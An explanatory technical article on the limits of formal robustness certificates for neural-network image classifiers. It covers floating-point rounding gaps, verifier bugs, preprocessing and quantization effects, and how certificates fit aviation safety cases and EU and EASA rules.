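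With a budget, we don't need to know how the errors are arranged, but we still need to know how many there are. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large object blocking the view, or a global change of light, would exceed the budget. Correlation between errors also affects how often this happens. Suppose a picture has 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel flips with probability 0.001, and the budget is 30 flipped pixels. If the pixels flip independently, about 8 pictures in 100 million exceed the budget. If whole rows of 100 pixels flip together, each row with probability 0.001, the average number of flipped pixels is the same, but 9.5% of pictures exceed the budget.

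A worst-case budget can also be far too strict. It includes the most harmful arrangement of errors, which random noise may never produce, so a verifier may reject a network that would work well. The linear classifier, for example, tolerated random noise of 20 brightness levels but had a counterexample at 2.3 levels. Webb and colleagues defend the failure rate where inputs arise by chance, but concede that the nearest counterexample may matter more if somebody is searching for it. Santa Cruz and colleagues' argument adds a second exception, in which the noise is accidental but nobody knows its distribution well enough to sample from it.

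The two approaches can be combined, since a proof for all noise within a budget limits the failure rate to the chance that the noise exceeds that budget. Engineers can estimate this chance from one number per picture, such as the count of flipped pixels, which they can measure on real recordings wherever they know what the noise-free picture should look like. The recordings contain whatever correlation the camera produces, so this step needs no noise model. If all 3,000 recordings in a sample are within the budget, the $3/n$ rule supports a rate below one in 1,000. The recordings have to be independent samples of the conditions in which the system will work, so 3,000 frames from one camera on one evening would not be enough.

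## From the verified model to the running system

A verifier analyses a network as a mathematical formula applied to an image that is already in the form the network expects. The running system is a program on a particular processor, and it receives images through several processing steps. A proof can therefore be correct for the formula but not hold for the running system, and later updates can make the system differ further from the formula.

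### Exact scores and rounded scores

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format (float32) keeps 24 binary digits, and the 64-bit format (float64) keeps 53. After each operation the processor rounds the result to a number it can store, so the order of a sum can matter. In float32, $2^{24}+1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, which gives

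$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

The order in which a program adds depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of images it handles at once.

Rounding can also destroy a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in place of functions that take more computation. SoftSign should never fall as $x$ grows, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to 0.93749994 at a very slightly larger $x$.

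The running program computes a margin $\hat m$. Most verifiers prove that $m(x') > 0$ throughout the perturbation set, but in the product, $\hat m(x') > 0$ must hold for every result its processor might produce. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call the first theoretical soundness and the second practical soundness. They note that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the mismatch the implementation gap.

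Carefully written verifiers round their bounds outwards, but this guarantees the result only for exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues proved that interval propagation with outward rounding always contains the exact sum, and also the rounded sum for the order of addition it follows. It can miss the rounded sums from other orders. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because the deployed network still runs at the lower precision.

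To test this, they built MNIST networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify nearly everything in others. One had 98.11% accuracy in float64 and 0.11% in float32. Another went from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when the program processed ten images at a time instead of one. They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on. None of the configurations detected the problem caused by the change of precision. In three tests that depended on the order of addition, all ten detected the problem in the easiest, four in the middle one, and none in the hardest.

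The hardest test is less alarming than the others because the network behaved normally in all eight environments tested. The verifiers missed an order that is possible but nobody had observed.

Honestly trained networks are also much less exposed to rounding errors than these networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched three honestly trained networks for certificates that rounding makes false. In float32, he found them only at Euclidean radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3, he found no certified test image with an 8-bit counterexample.

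The result changed when Murray deliberately altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an accuracy test would hardly have revealed the change. Yet 24 of its 9,549 certified images had counterexamples, as did 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified images. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher. Developers who download weights from a stranger have more reason to worry about rounding than those who train the network themselves.

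### A certificate that includes rounding

Murray also offers a remedy. It starts from a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how much the margin between two classes can change per unit of Euclidean distance. In exact arithmetic, $m(x) > L\varepsilon$ proves robustness within radius $\varepsilon$. No such constant exists for the rounded network, because rounding can move a score by a fixed amount however close two images are. The new check therefore keeps the exact network's constant and subtracts two allowances for rounding:

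$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0$$

The program can compute only the rounded margin at $x$. Subtracting $E_{\text{centre}}$ gives a lower bound on the exact margin at $x$, and also subtracting $L\varepsilon$ gives a lower bound on the exact margin at every image in the ball. Subtracting $E_{\text{ball}}$ from that gives a lower bound on the rounded margin at every image in the ball. This final bound must be positive for each competing class, and a separate calculation must rule out numbers too large for the format.

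The rounding bound for each weighted sum holds for every order of addition, which answers one of the main objections from Szász and colleagues. But the bound assumes the hardware rounds each operation in the standard way, so it doesn't cover processors that fuse several operations into one.

The cost is a loss of certified accuracy, shown here for float32:

| Test set | Radius | Exact arithmetic | Float32 | Float32, with measurements |
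|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

In float64 nothing is lost. In float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, the method certifies no image at all.

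The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy, while the 62-character network, which has the same architecture, loses less than one point. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the image relative to the radius. The rounding allowance grows with the Euclidean length of the image, and $L\varepsilon$ grows with the radius. The length plus the radius is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the characters.

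The last column replaces part of the worst-case allowance with measurements. The program also runs each image in float64 and records how much the float32 values differ from the float64 ones. This recovers over half of the CIFAR-10 loss, which means much of that loss comes from a loose bound rather than from real errors.

So far the method covers only simple fully connected networks, and the CIFAR-10 network labels just 57.7% of clean images correctly. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, in the network and in their own calculations. The competition results and the Airbus proofs depend on that assumption.

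A more direct approach is to verify the program's code. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, lacks the detail this requires, so Manino and colleagues wrote 912 verification problems with known answers as complete C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Eight general-purpose software verifiers gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

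### Faults in the verifier

False proofs also come from ordinary programming errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined an earlier tool that uses the same Lipschitz check. They found one fault in its calculation of the Lipschitz constants, one in its final comparison of scores and one caused by rounding. To demonstrate the first, they prepared an MNIST network for which the tool reported 98.42% certified accuracy at radius 1.58. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images the tool had certified as robust.

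The tool's method was also unsound by design. It estimated the most that each layer can stretch a change by measuring the stretch in one direction, so the estimate could be too low but never too high. If the true maximum is 2 in each of five layers and the estimate is 1.9, the combined estimate is $1.9^5 \approx 24.8$ instead of 32, and the tool would certify radii up to 29% too large.

Tobler and colleagues replaced this with a method that approaches the maximum from above, and wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. Its certified accuracy was within 0.01 points of the earlier tool's on MNIST and within 0.22 on CIFAR-10, so soundness reduced accuracy very little. However, computing the constants for CIFAR-10 took 19 hours, which Murray later cut to 19.5 seconds by using float64 and tracking the rounding error.

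Even this certifier issued the false certificates that Murray found at tiny radii. Its code meets its specification, but the specification describes the network in exact arithmetic, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. For Murray's newer certifier, a proof assistant has checked the theory, including its treatment of rounding, but not the Python program that applies it.

Developers of larger verifiers rely on tests with known answers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides 26 small networks trained to contain a total of 206 counterexamples that standard attacks cannot find. On one network with nine counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly certified all nine images as robust when they split on ReLUs. Both tools computed bounds with the same software library, which mishandled layers that average overlapping or widely spaced windows. The library's developers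 have since fixed the fault, but it shows that a second verifier is a weak check on the first if they share code.

The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly claimed to verify 19 of 20 problems with planted counterexamples in two small vision transformers. Its developers suspect that the connection to an outside solver caused the errors, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown. In that year's competition, Marabou had claimed to verify every problem in a transformer benchmark. No other tool could refute any of these claims, so comparing the tools' results could not expose the error.

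### How processing changes the error model

Suppose the arithmetic and the verifier are both sound. The proof still concerns the image that enters the network, while the noise arises in the sensor. Many processing steps replace each pixel with a weighted sum of others. If the weights are $g_1, \dots, g_k$, the step multiplies

- the standard deviation of independent noise by $\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$
- the radius of an L-infinity ball by $\sum |g_i|$
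- a brightness shift by $\sum g_i$

| Step | Independent noise | L-infinity radius | Brightness shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each 7-by-7 block | 1/7 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep one pixel from each block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise with a 3-by-3 average | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sharpen (centre 2, four sides −1/4) | 2.06 | 3 | 1 |

The first two rows fit the Airbus classifier, whose images Elboher and colleagues reduced from 224 to 32 pixels a side. The paper does not state the resampling method. If the software averages 7-by-7 blocks, independent noise shrinks sevenfold, but a brightness shift does not change. The radius of the norm ball does not change either, because an attacker could move all 49 pixels of a block in the same direction. Simple bilinear interpolation would not reduce the noise, since each new pixel's centre falls exactly on the middle pixel of its block.

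The choice determines whether the Airbus noise proofs cover sensor noise. In a mid-grey picture, the phone sensor's raw noise has a standard deviation of 0.047. On the full 224-by-224 crop, the largest change to any pixel is typically about 0.20. Block averaging reduces this to about 0.023, well below 0.05, the smallest noise radius that Elboher and colleagues verified. An image with a proof at that radius would be safe from practically all such noise. If the software instead keeps one pixel per block, the largest change is about 0.16, and the same proof covers almost none of the noise.

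Averaging reduces structured noise less than independent noise. If each row of sensor pixels has its own random shift, a block averages only seven independent values, so the noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$. Averaging also doesn't undo the clipping of upward errors, which darkens white areas by about 0.026 on average for the phone sensor, or nearly seven brightness levels.

A denoiser with fixed weights is also easy to include in a proof, as a layer prepended to the classifier. Including it helps the verifier by excluding the strong checkerboard patterns that a norm ball placed after the denoiser would allow. In denoisers that adapt to edges, a small change in the image can alter the weights, so the output may change by more than the input did.

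Rounding to 8 bits preserves an L-infinity radius that is a whole number of brightness levels, but enlarges any other radius to the next whole number, so 1.5 levels becomes 2. Rounding also means that a single parameter no longer fully describes a uniform brightness change. Two pixels with values of 100.0 and 100.3 levels are both stored as 100, but if both are brightened by 0.4 before storage, they are stored as 100 and 101. To cover such differences, a perturbation set around the stored picture must let each pixel vary independently by up to one extra level. This brings back thousands of free parameters, though each has a small range.

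JPEG compression rounds more coarsely. One of the 64 numbers it stores for each block is eight times the block's average brightness. If the rounding step for that number is 16, the average moves to the nearest multiple of two levels, so a brightness shift of less than one level either disappears or becomes a shift of two levels. Noise patterns weaker than half a rounding step also disappear, while stronger ones may remain as waves across the block. A prepended layer can cover every outcome by letting each of the 64 numbers vary by up to half its rounding step, but this again requires as many free parameters as pixels. The noise-trained network failed on lightly compressed ImageNet-C files, so ignoring compression is risky.

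### Where to place the error model

An error model is most faithful when it is applied where the change arises and the verified function includes every later step. This is practical for steps such as averaging and other fixed weighted sums.

Camera firmware is often secret or too complex for this. The developer can then define the error model at the network's input, as Elboher and colleagues did, but should also measure the errors there. Photographing a still scene many times through the complete processing chain shows how much noise remains and how errors in neighbouring pixels correlate. The error model should describe only this remaining noise, so the developer should not use a figure measured at the sensor.

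Sampling methods avoid most of these difficulties. The developer adds noise to raw images, runs each noisy image through the real processing software and counts the errors, and no step has to be linear.

The chain also includes the component that finds an object and crops it out of the image. If a detector in the finished Airbus system misplaces a crop by seven pixels, the network's input shifts by one pixel. The verified changes in noise, brightness and contrast do not include such a shift.

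### Quantization, retraining and other updates

Developers often quantize a finished network, storing its weights, and sometimes its intermediate values, in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This produces a different function, so a proof about the original network does not automatically apply to it. If the original margin is at least $\mu$ on the whole perturbation set, and quantization changes the margin by at most $\delta$ anywhere in that set, the new margin is at least $\mu - \delta$, and the proof carries over when $\mu > \delta$.

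If quantization rounds the two-pixel classifier's constant from 0.2 to 0.1875, the nearest multiple of 1/16, then $\delta$ is 0.0125. At radius 0.08, the lowest margin falls from 0.04 to 0.0275, and the proof still holds. At radius 0.095, the lowest margin falls from 0.01 to −0.0025, so the quantized classifier has a counterexample that the original did not have.

For this calculation, the developer has to ask the verifier for a proof that the margin is at least $\mu$, because a verifier usually stops and reports "robust" as soon as its bound is positive. The limit $\delta$ must also hold over the whole set, so comparing the two networks on test images doesn't establish it. Murray mentions differential verification, which bounds the difference between a network and its quantized version over a region, but assumes exact arithmetic for both.

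The alternative is to verify the quantized network directly. A verifier can over-approximate the rounding of each intermediate value as an error of up to half a quantization step. Fixed-point arithmetic uses whole numbers, which a processor adds exactly in any order as long as the total does not overflow, so Szász and colleagues name it as a possible route to practical soundness.

Networks that use short floating-point formats are harder to certify. Hardware makers offer 16-bit and even 8-bit formats for neural networks, but float16 is already too coarse for Murray's certifier. Some processors multiply in float16 but add in float32, which loses less precision. Murray leaves that case to future work.

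Developers must repeat the proofs after retraining a model, so the time the proofs take limits how often they can update it. Murray's certifier needs under a minute and a half to recompute the constants and check all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in its basic mode. The lens queries in veriFIRE took over 6,000 hours of verifier time. Those proofs describe a real sensor, unlike proofs over a Euclidean ball, but a team that retrains every month could hardly repeat them.

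Other updates affect only part of the evidence:

| Change | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|
| New weights | every proof, unless a bound on the difference is small enough |
| New processor, library or batch size | the rounding analysis |
| New resizing, denoising or compression | the error model, and the proofs if the old set no longer contains the new one |
| New camera or exposure settings | the calibration, and the proofs if the noise leaves the verified set |
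| A soundness fix in the verifier | every proof that the faulty code could have affected |

After any of these changes, testing the new system on old counterexamples takes seconds and may show that an error persists, but passing this check proves nothing about the rest of the perturbation set.

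## What a robustness certificate adds to a safety case

The developer of a safety-critical product usually has to give the approving authority a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in its operating domain. The operating domain is the range of weather, light, places and sensors the product has to work with. A robustness certificate can be part of the evidence. The word "certified" causes some confusion because in aviation it means that an authority has approved a product, while a network with 90% certified accuracy may have no approval.

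For the Airbus taxiing classifier, a certificate might state that the answer for one photograph of a vehicle stays "vehicle" under every brightness shift of up to 0.5. The safety case needs a claim more like "the system fails to warn the pilot of an obstacle on fewer than one flight in 100,000" (an invented figure). To get from one to the other, the developer also has to show that:

- the photograph really shows a vehicle
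- the test photographs represent what aircraft meet while taxiing
- real disturbances stay inside the verified set
- the network is also robust on photographs that nobody has verified
- errors don't persist from frame to frame
- the rest of the system copes with the errors that remain

### Labels, test images and disturbances

A verifier does not check whether an image's label is correct. Elboher and colleagues cut their "nothing" images from places where no object had been found. If a person stood there unnoticed, the certificate proves that the network classifies that person as "nothing" at every brightness in the range. A network can therefore have a real error rate of about 1% on a test set with 1% wrong labels, even if a verifier certifies every image.

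The test images also have to match the operating domain. Wang and colleagues quote a 2022 draft of the standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, which defines a network's domain as its possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. In the Airbus recordings, photographs from one flight share an aircraft, a camera and often the weather, so the number of independent samples is closer to the number of flights (400) than to the number of photographs. If a system made no errors on 400 flights, the $3/n$ rule would support only the claim that it errs on fewer than 0.75% of flights, and only if future flights resemble the recorded ones.

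The verified set is the next assumption. Suppose a share $c$ of all undisturbed images in the operating domain are ones that the network classifies correctly and robustly. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error}) \le (1 - c) + \mathbb{P}(\text{disturbance outside the verified set})$$

Certified accuracy on a representative, correctly labelled test set estimates a lower bound on $c$. It contains no information about the last term, which the developer has to measure on real recordings.

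### Why 90% certified accuracy is not a 10% failure rate

Take an invented classifier for speed-limit signs and 1,000 test photographs:

| Result | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Correct and proved robust | 900 |
| Wrong before any alteration | 40 |
| Correct, but the verifier found a counterexample | 30 |
| Correct, verifier ran out of time | 30 |

Certified accuracy is 90%, or 900 of 1,000 test photographs. Suppose the classifier is used in a car where every disturbance stays inside the verified set and the signs resemble the test photographs. The 900 certified photographs cause no errors, and the 40 that were already misclassified presumably still do. If disturbances hit a counterexample once in 1,000 times, the 30 photographs with known counterexamples add only 0.003 percentage points to the failure rate. If the 30 undecided photographs are robust, the total failure rate is about 4%.

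In winter, one image in five shows fog or snow that the verified set doesn't contain, and the network gets half of those wrong. The failure rate rises to

$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 13.2\%$$

although nothing about the network or its certificates has changed. The inequality above allows up to 30% in this case.

So the 10% is an upper bound only under conditions that can't be established from the certificate. It is also estimated from a sample. With 900 successes in 1,000 independent photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 88% to 92%.

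### Photographs that nobody has verified

Suppose the verifier certifies every image in a test set of 10,000. The proofs guarantee robustness to the verified disturbances for those images, but not for the new images the camera will record. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 0.03% of new images could still lack this robustness. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 108,000 frames in an hour, of which up to about 32 could lack it.

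Verification therefore removes the need to sample disturbances, but the developer still has to sample scenes. More computing time can't substitute for collecting and labeling more photographs, and for rare situations, such as a person lying on a taxiway, there may be hardly any to collect.

### Successive frames and the whole system

A camera sees each object in many frames, but how much this helps depends on whether the classifier's errors are independent from frame to frame. Suppose the classifier misses a vehicle in 5% of frames, and the system warns the pilot if it recognises the vehicle in at least three of five frames. If the errors are independent, the system fails to warn for 0.12% of vehicles. If an error in one frame always recurs in the other four, it fails for 5%, about 40 times as many. Low sun, a dirty lens and an unusual paint scheme all last longer than five frames, so the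 actual failure rate may be closer to 5%.

Worst-case proofs have an advantage over failure rates from independent noise samples, because the proofs hold whether or not the disturbances repeat.

The cost of an error depends on what the system does with it. If the Airbus network calls a vehicle an aircraft, the pilot may still get a warning, but if it calls a person "nothing", there is no warning. Local robustness treats both as failures. A developer could instead verify, for each image that shows an object,

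$$\max(f_{\text{aircraft}}, f_{\text{vehicle}}, f_{\text{person}}) - f_{\text{nothing}} > 0$$

This is easier to satisfy than local robustness, since confusion among the three objects no longer counts, and it is closer to the hazard.

For large aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. No realistic collection of photographs can show that a classifier alone is this reliable. The safety case therefore has to rely on several safeguards, such as the pilot, radar and ground control, and show that a single cause doesn't make them fail together. Fog, for example, obscures the view of both the camera and the pilot.

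A proof that software meets a requirement is also useful only if the requirement is right. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) presents DO-178, the standard for conventional airborne software, as a model for AI, and reports that no commercial crash is attributed to a failure in software certified under it. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software followed faulty requirements and pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. For an image classifier, the perturbation set is part of the requirement, so the safety case has to justify that set separately from the proof.

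### What the rules ask for

The relevant texts differ in legal force:

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | binding law; applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EASA, notice of proposed amendment 2025-07 | proposal of November 2025 |
| EASA, Concept Paper on AI, Issue 02 | guidance of March 2024 |
| EASA, Concept Paper on AI, Issue 03 | proposed guidance of June 2026 |
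| SAE and EUROCAE, ARP6983 / ED-324 | industry standard in preparation |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | voluntary standard of 2023 |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their security measures must address adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not specify an error model, a perturbation radius or a minimum accuracy.

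The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law.

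Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 of the Act changes the basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take the Act's requirements into account. EASA responded with its 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

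Until such rules exist, developers work from EASA's guidance. Issue 02 of the Concept Paper covers AI that assists or cooperates with people. The proposed Issue 03 adds advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments on the proposal until 12 August.

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed questions for an authority to ask a developer. How did the developer select and label the data, and do the data represent the operating domain? Does the evidence cover abnormal and edge-case conditions? How does the evidence connect to the safety assessment? How will anyone notice if performance degrades in service? With a robustness certificate, a developer can answer part of the question about robustness and almost none of the others.

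Neither that paper nor EASA's summary of the 2025 proposal specifies an error model or a radius. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can assess stability and robustness for some key objectives, but recommended no particular method or tool. Elboher and colleagues report that EASA has indicated that verification will probably count as a means of compliance, but has pointed to its limited scalability and expressiveness.

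A robustness certificate also covers only part of the domain that a safety case must address. As *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes them, EASA's objectives call for evidence of stable and robust behaviour across the entire operating domain, including edge cases, but formal verification takes so much computation that it is limited to bounded local regions. The paper's alternative is to check whether a network agrees with a policy at every point of a discretised input space. This can work for a network with a handful of inputs, but not for an image classifier, because a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about $10^{2466}$ possible values.

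The standard in preparation, ARP6983 / ED-324, comes from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. Under it, developers first design and validate the trained model, then implement it and verify it on the target hardware, where the rounding and quantization problems arise. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

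Its publication has been delayed. Committee slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists it as under development. A version of the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026. Some developers already design for it. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a system intended to comply with the draft, with requirements written as thresholds on measured performance, with confidence intervals.

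ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the only text in the table devoted to formal methods for robustness. Its published scope covers how to select, apply and manage these methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. The scope does not specify an error model or radius, so a developer could follow the standard and still verify robustness over an irrelevant set of inputs.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that a legal robustness requirement becomes workable only with documented test suites, fault models and acceptance criteria. For image classifiers, the developer currently has to propose all of these, and so has an incentive to choose a set the network passes. For the Airbus network, wide brightness shifts give a much better figure than mild worst-case noise. An authority that receives either figure should ask which measurements of the camera and the airport justify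 the set.

The safety case should also explain why the verifier can be trusted. EASA's conference paper proposes that AI-based tools may not need qualification, a formal assessment of the tool itself, if someone independently checks all their outputs. DO-178C, the current version of the software standard, treats conventional verification tools similarly. Proofs that a small, separate program can check would therefore help with approval as well as catching bugs.

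### The argument that certificates are not security

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They write about deliberate attacks, but much of their argument also applies to accidental disturbances.

A certificate gives the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently, so a wrong label can have a certificate too. In published experiments, researchers know the correct labels and can discard wrong ones, but a deployed system has no correct labels to check against. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that the existence of a certificate isn't enough to tell whether somebody has attacked the image.

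In the two-pixel classifier, the clean image (0.5, 0.5) has a certified radius of just under 0.1. If an attacker moves it to (0.8, 0.2), the classifier gives a wrong answer with margin −0.4, and no further change of less than 0.2 per pixel alters that answer. The attacked image therefore has twice the certified radius of the clean one. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked images may tend to have smaller certificates, because they often lie near a decision boundary, but call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. They give the more extreme example of a useless classifier that certifies every image because it always favours the same class with a vote share of 0.75.

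They also stress that an attacker need not stay within the certified set. Their second theorem converts a radius from one distance measure to another. A proof for the L-infinity ball of radius 2/255 covers Euclidean changes only up to length 2/255, because a longer change concentrated in one pixel would fall outside the ball. Rotations and shifts usually lie outside both kinds of ball. Other attacks, such as planting hidden behaviour in the network during training, don't alter the image at all.

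A certificate can help an attacker narrow the search for a counterexample, because it identifies a region that contains none. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. This offers limited protection against an attacker who has a copy of the network and can run a verifier on it.

The rest of the paper covers what a buyer would need to know. Researchers rarely compare how much computing different methods need. The annual verification competition does, but it leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods. A radius of 2 means little unless the buyer knows how far apart the images in a collection are, since all of them might lie within that distance of each other, or none might. Most certification code is research software, and the paper points to OpenDP, an open data privacy project whose reviewers check both proofs and code, as an example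 to follow.

Cullen and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none, to which they reply that the word "guarantee" encourages users to neglect other defences. The second is that only experts currently use these tools, to which they reply that people without technical training will eventually make decisions based on the results, so researchers should explain the limits now.

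The theorem about wrong answers is correct, but it matters most for systems in use. Certified accuracy on a labelled test set counts only correct answers, so the constant classifier would score about 10% on ten equally common classes, and nobody would think it safe. The paper supports its prediction about complacency with an analogy to data privacy, where companies can use guarantees as advertising, but it does not study how engineers or regulators react to certificates. The prediction still seems plausible, because people can easily misread "90% certified" as "10% failures".

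### Certifying images while the system runs

A system could handle unverified photographs by computing a certificate for each image as it arrives. Suppose the camera delivers a noisy image $x'$, and the verifier proves that every image within $\epsilon$ of it gets the same answer. If the noise changed no pixel by more than $\epsilon$, the undisturbed image $x$ is one of those images, so the noise hasn't changed the answer.

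This works because distance is the same in both directions, but blur isn't reversible in this way. A run-time proof for a blurred image covers *further* blur but usually not the original sharp image, so it doesn't show whether the existing blur has already caused an error.

Most methods are too slow to certify each image as it arrives. At 30 frames per second, the system has 33 milliseconds per image. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies would take about 150 seconds per image at the ImageNet speed reported in 2019, and complete verifiers can take minutes. Lipschitz methods suit the task better because the developer computes the Lipschitz constant once, and each new image then requires only one run of the network and a comparison of scores. Cullen and colleagues note that these methods support fewer network designs and often give smaller radii than smoothing.

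Some Lipschitz networks build a robustness check into their output and abstain when the scores are too close. For any two images within $\epsilon$ of each other, such a network gives the same answer or abstains on at least one of them. This holds for all images, not just those in a certified test set. It guarantees only consistency, so the shared answer may be wrong.

Cullen and colleagues consider the *absence* of a certificate the only reliable information a deployed system can act on. An invented example shows how useful this information might be. The network classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly, and the verifier certifies 700 of the correct answers and 50 of the wrong ones. Certified answers are then wrong 6.7% of the time, and uncertified ones 40% of the time. A system that hands uncertified images to a person would remove two-thirds of the errors, but it would also hand over 150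 images that it had classified correctly.

Such a system needs a fallback for when it abstains. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left up to a third of the CIFAR-10 images without a certificate at radius 2/255, and an attacker could cause more abstentions. If the fallback is a pilot who has to take over for every third frame, the pilot would probably switch the system off.

### What certificates can contribute

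Verifiers can find failures that tests miss. Marabou, for example, found one at a haze density that a binary search had skipped. In veriFIRE, Refaeli and colleagues trace each counterexample to a particular background texture or target configuration, then add training data of that kind and retrain. Engineers can confirm a counterexample by running the network, so one from a realistic error model is useful even if the rest of the safety case is weak.

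The worst case is also the right thing to check for some accidental disturbances. Suppose the veriFIRE network misses every faint fire when the sensor's blur parameter falls in a narrow part of its tolerance range, as happens with one sensor in 1,000. An aircraft with such a sensor would miss faint fires on every flight, even though the average miss rate across all sensors would be 0.1%, which may look acceptable. A proof over the whole tolerance range would rule this out, while random sampling would need about 3,000 simulated sensors to have a 95% chance of including at least one that fails.

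Certificates can also help a developer choose between candidate networks. The comparison requires the same images, perturbation set, verifier and time limit for each network, but the share of images certified doesn't have to equal a failure rate. The result is weak if the networks' certified shares differ by less than the share of images the verifier left undecided, or by less than the variation between training seeds. It also applies only to the disturbance tested. For example, the traffic-sign network with the larger norm-ball radius sometimes tolerated less haze.

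A robustness certificate is most useful in a safety case when it covers a narrow requirement with physical limits. Refaeli and colleagues set the alert threshold from the false-alarm rate that users would accept, which they measured on flight recordings. They took the lowest fire intensity from earlier simulations, the highest from the limits of the sensor, and the blur range from manufacturing tolerances. Each number has a source outside the network, unlike the customary perturbation bound of 8/255. If the simulated blur is accurate enough, each of the 548 proofs supports a claim an engineer can use: against this background, no sensor within tolerance makes the network miss a fire of at least this intensity.

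That still leaves 1,463 backgrounds without a proof. The verified network also never receives images of fires that the first network in the chain fails to detect. Tests, monitoring in service and independent safeguards have to cover both gaps.

Neither industrial study provides a precedent for approval. The Airbus classifier was a prototype. Refaeli and colleagues describe their networks as already deployed in the operational system, but also write that Elbit is still considering the system for use on aircraft. They don't claim that an authority accepted the proofs as evidence, and they expect verification to need more work, mainly on scalability, before it can become part of the standard development process.
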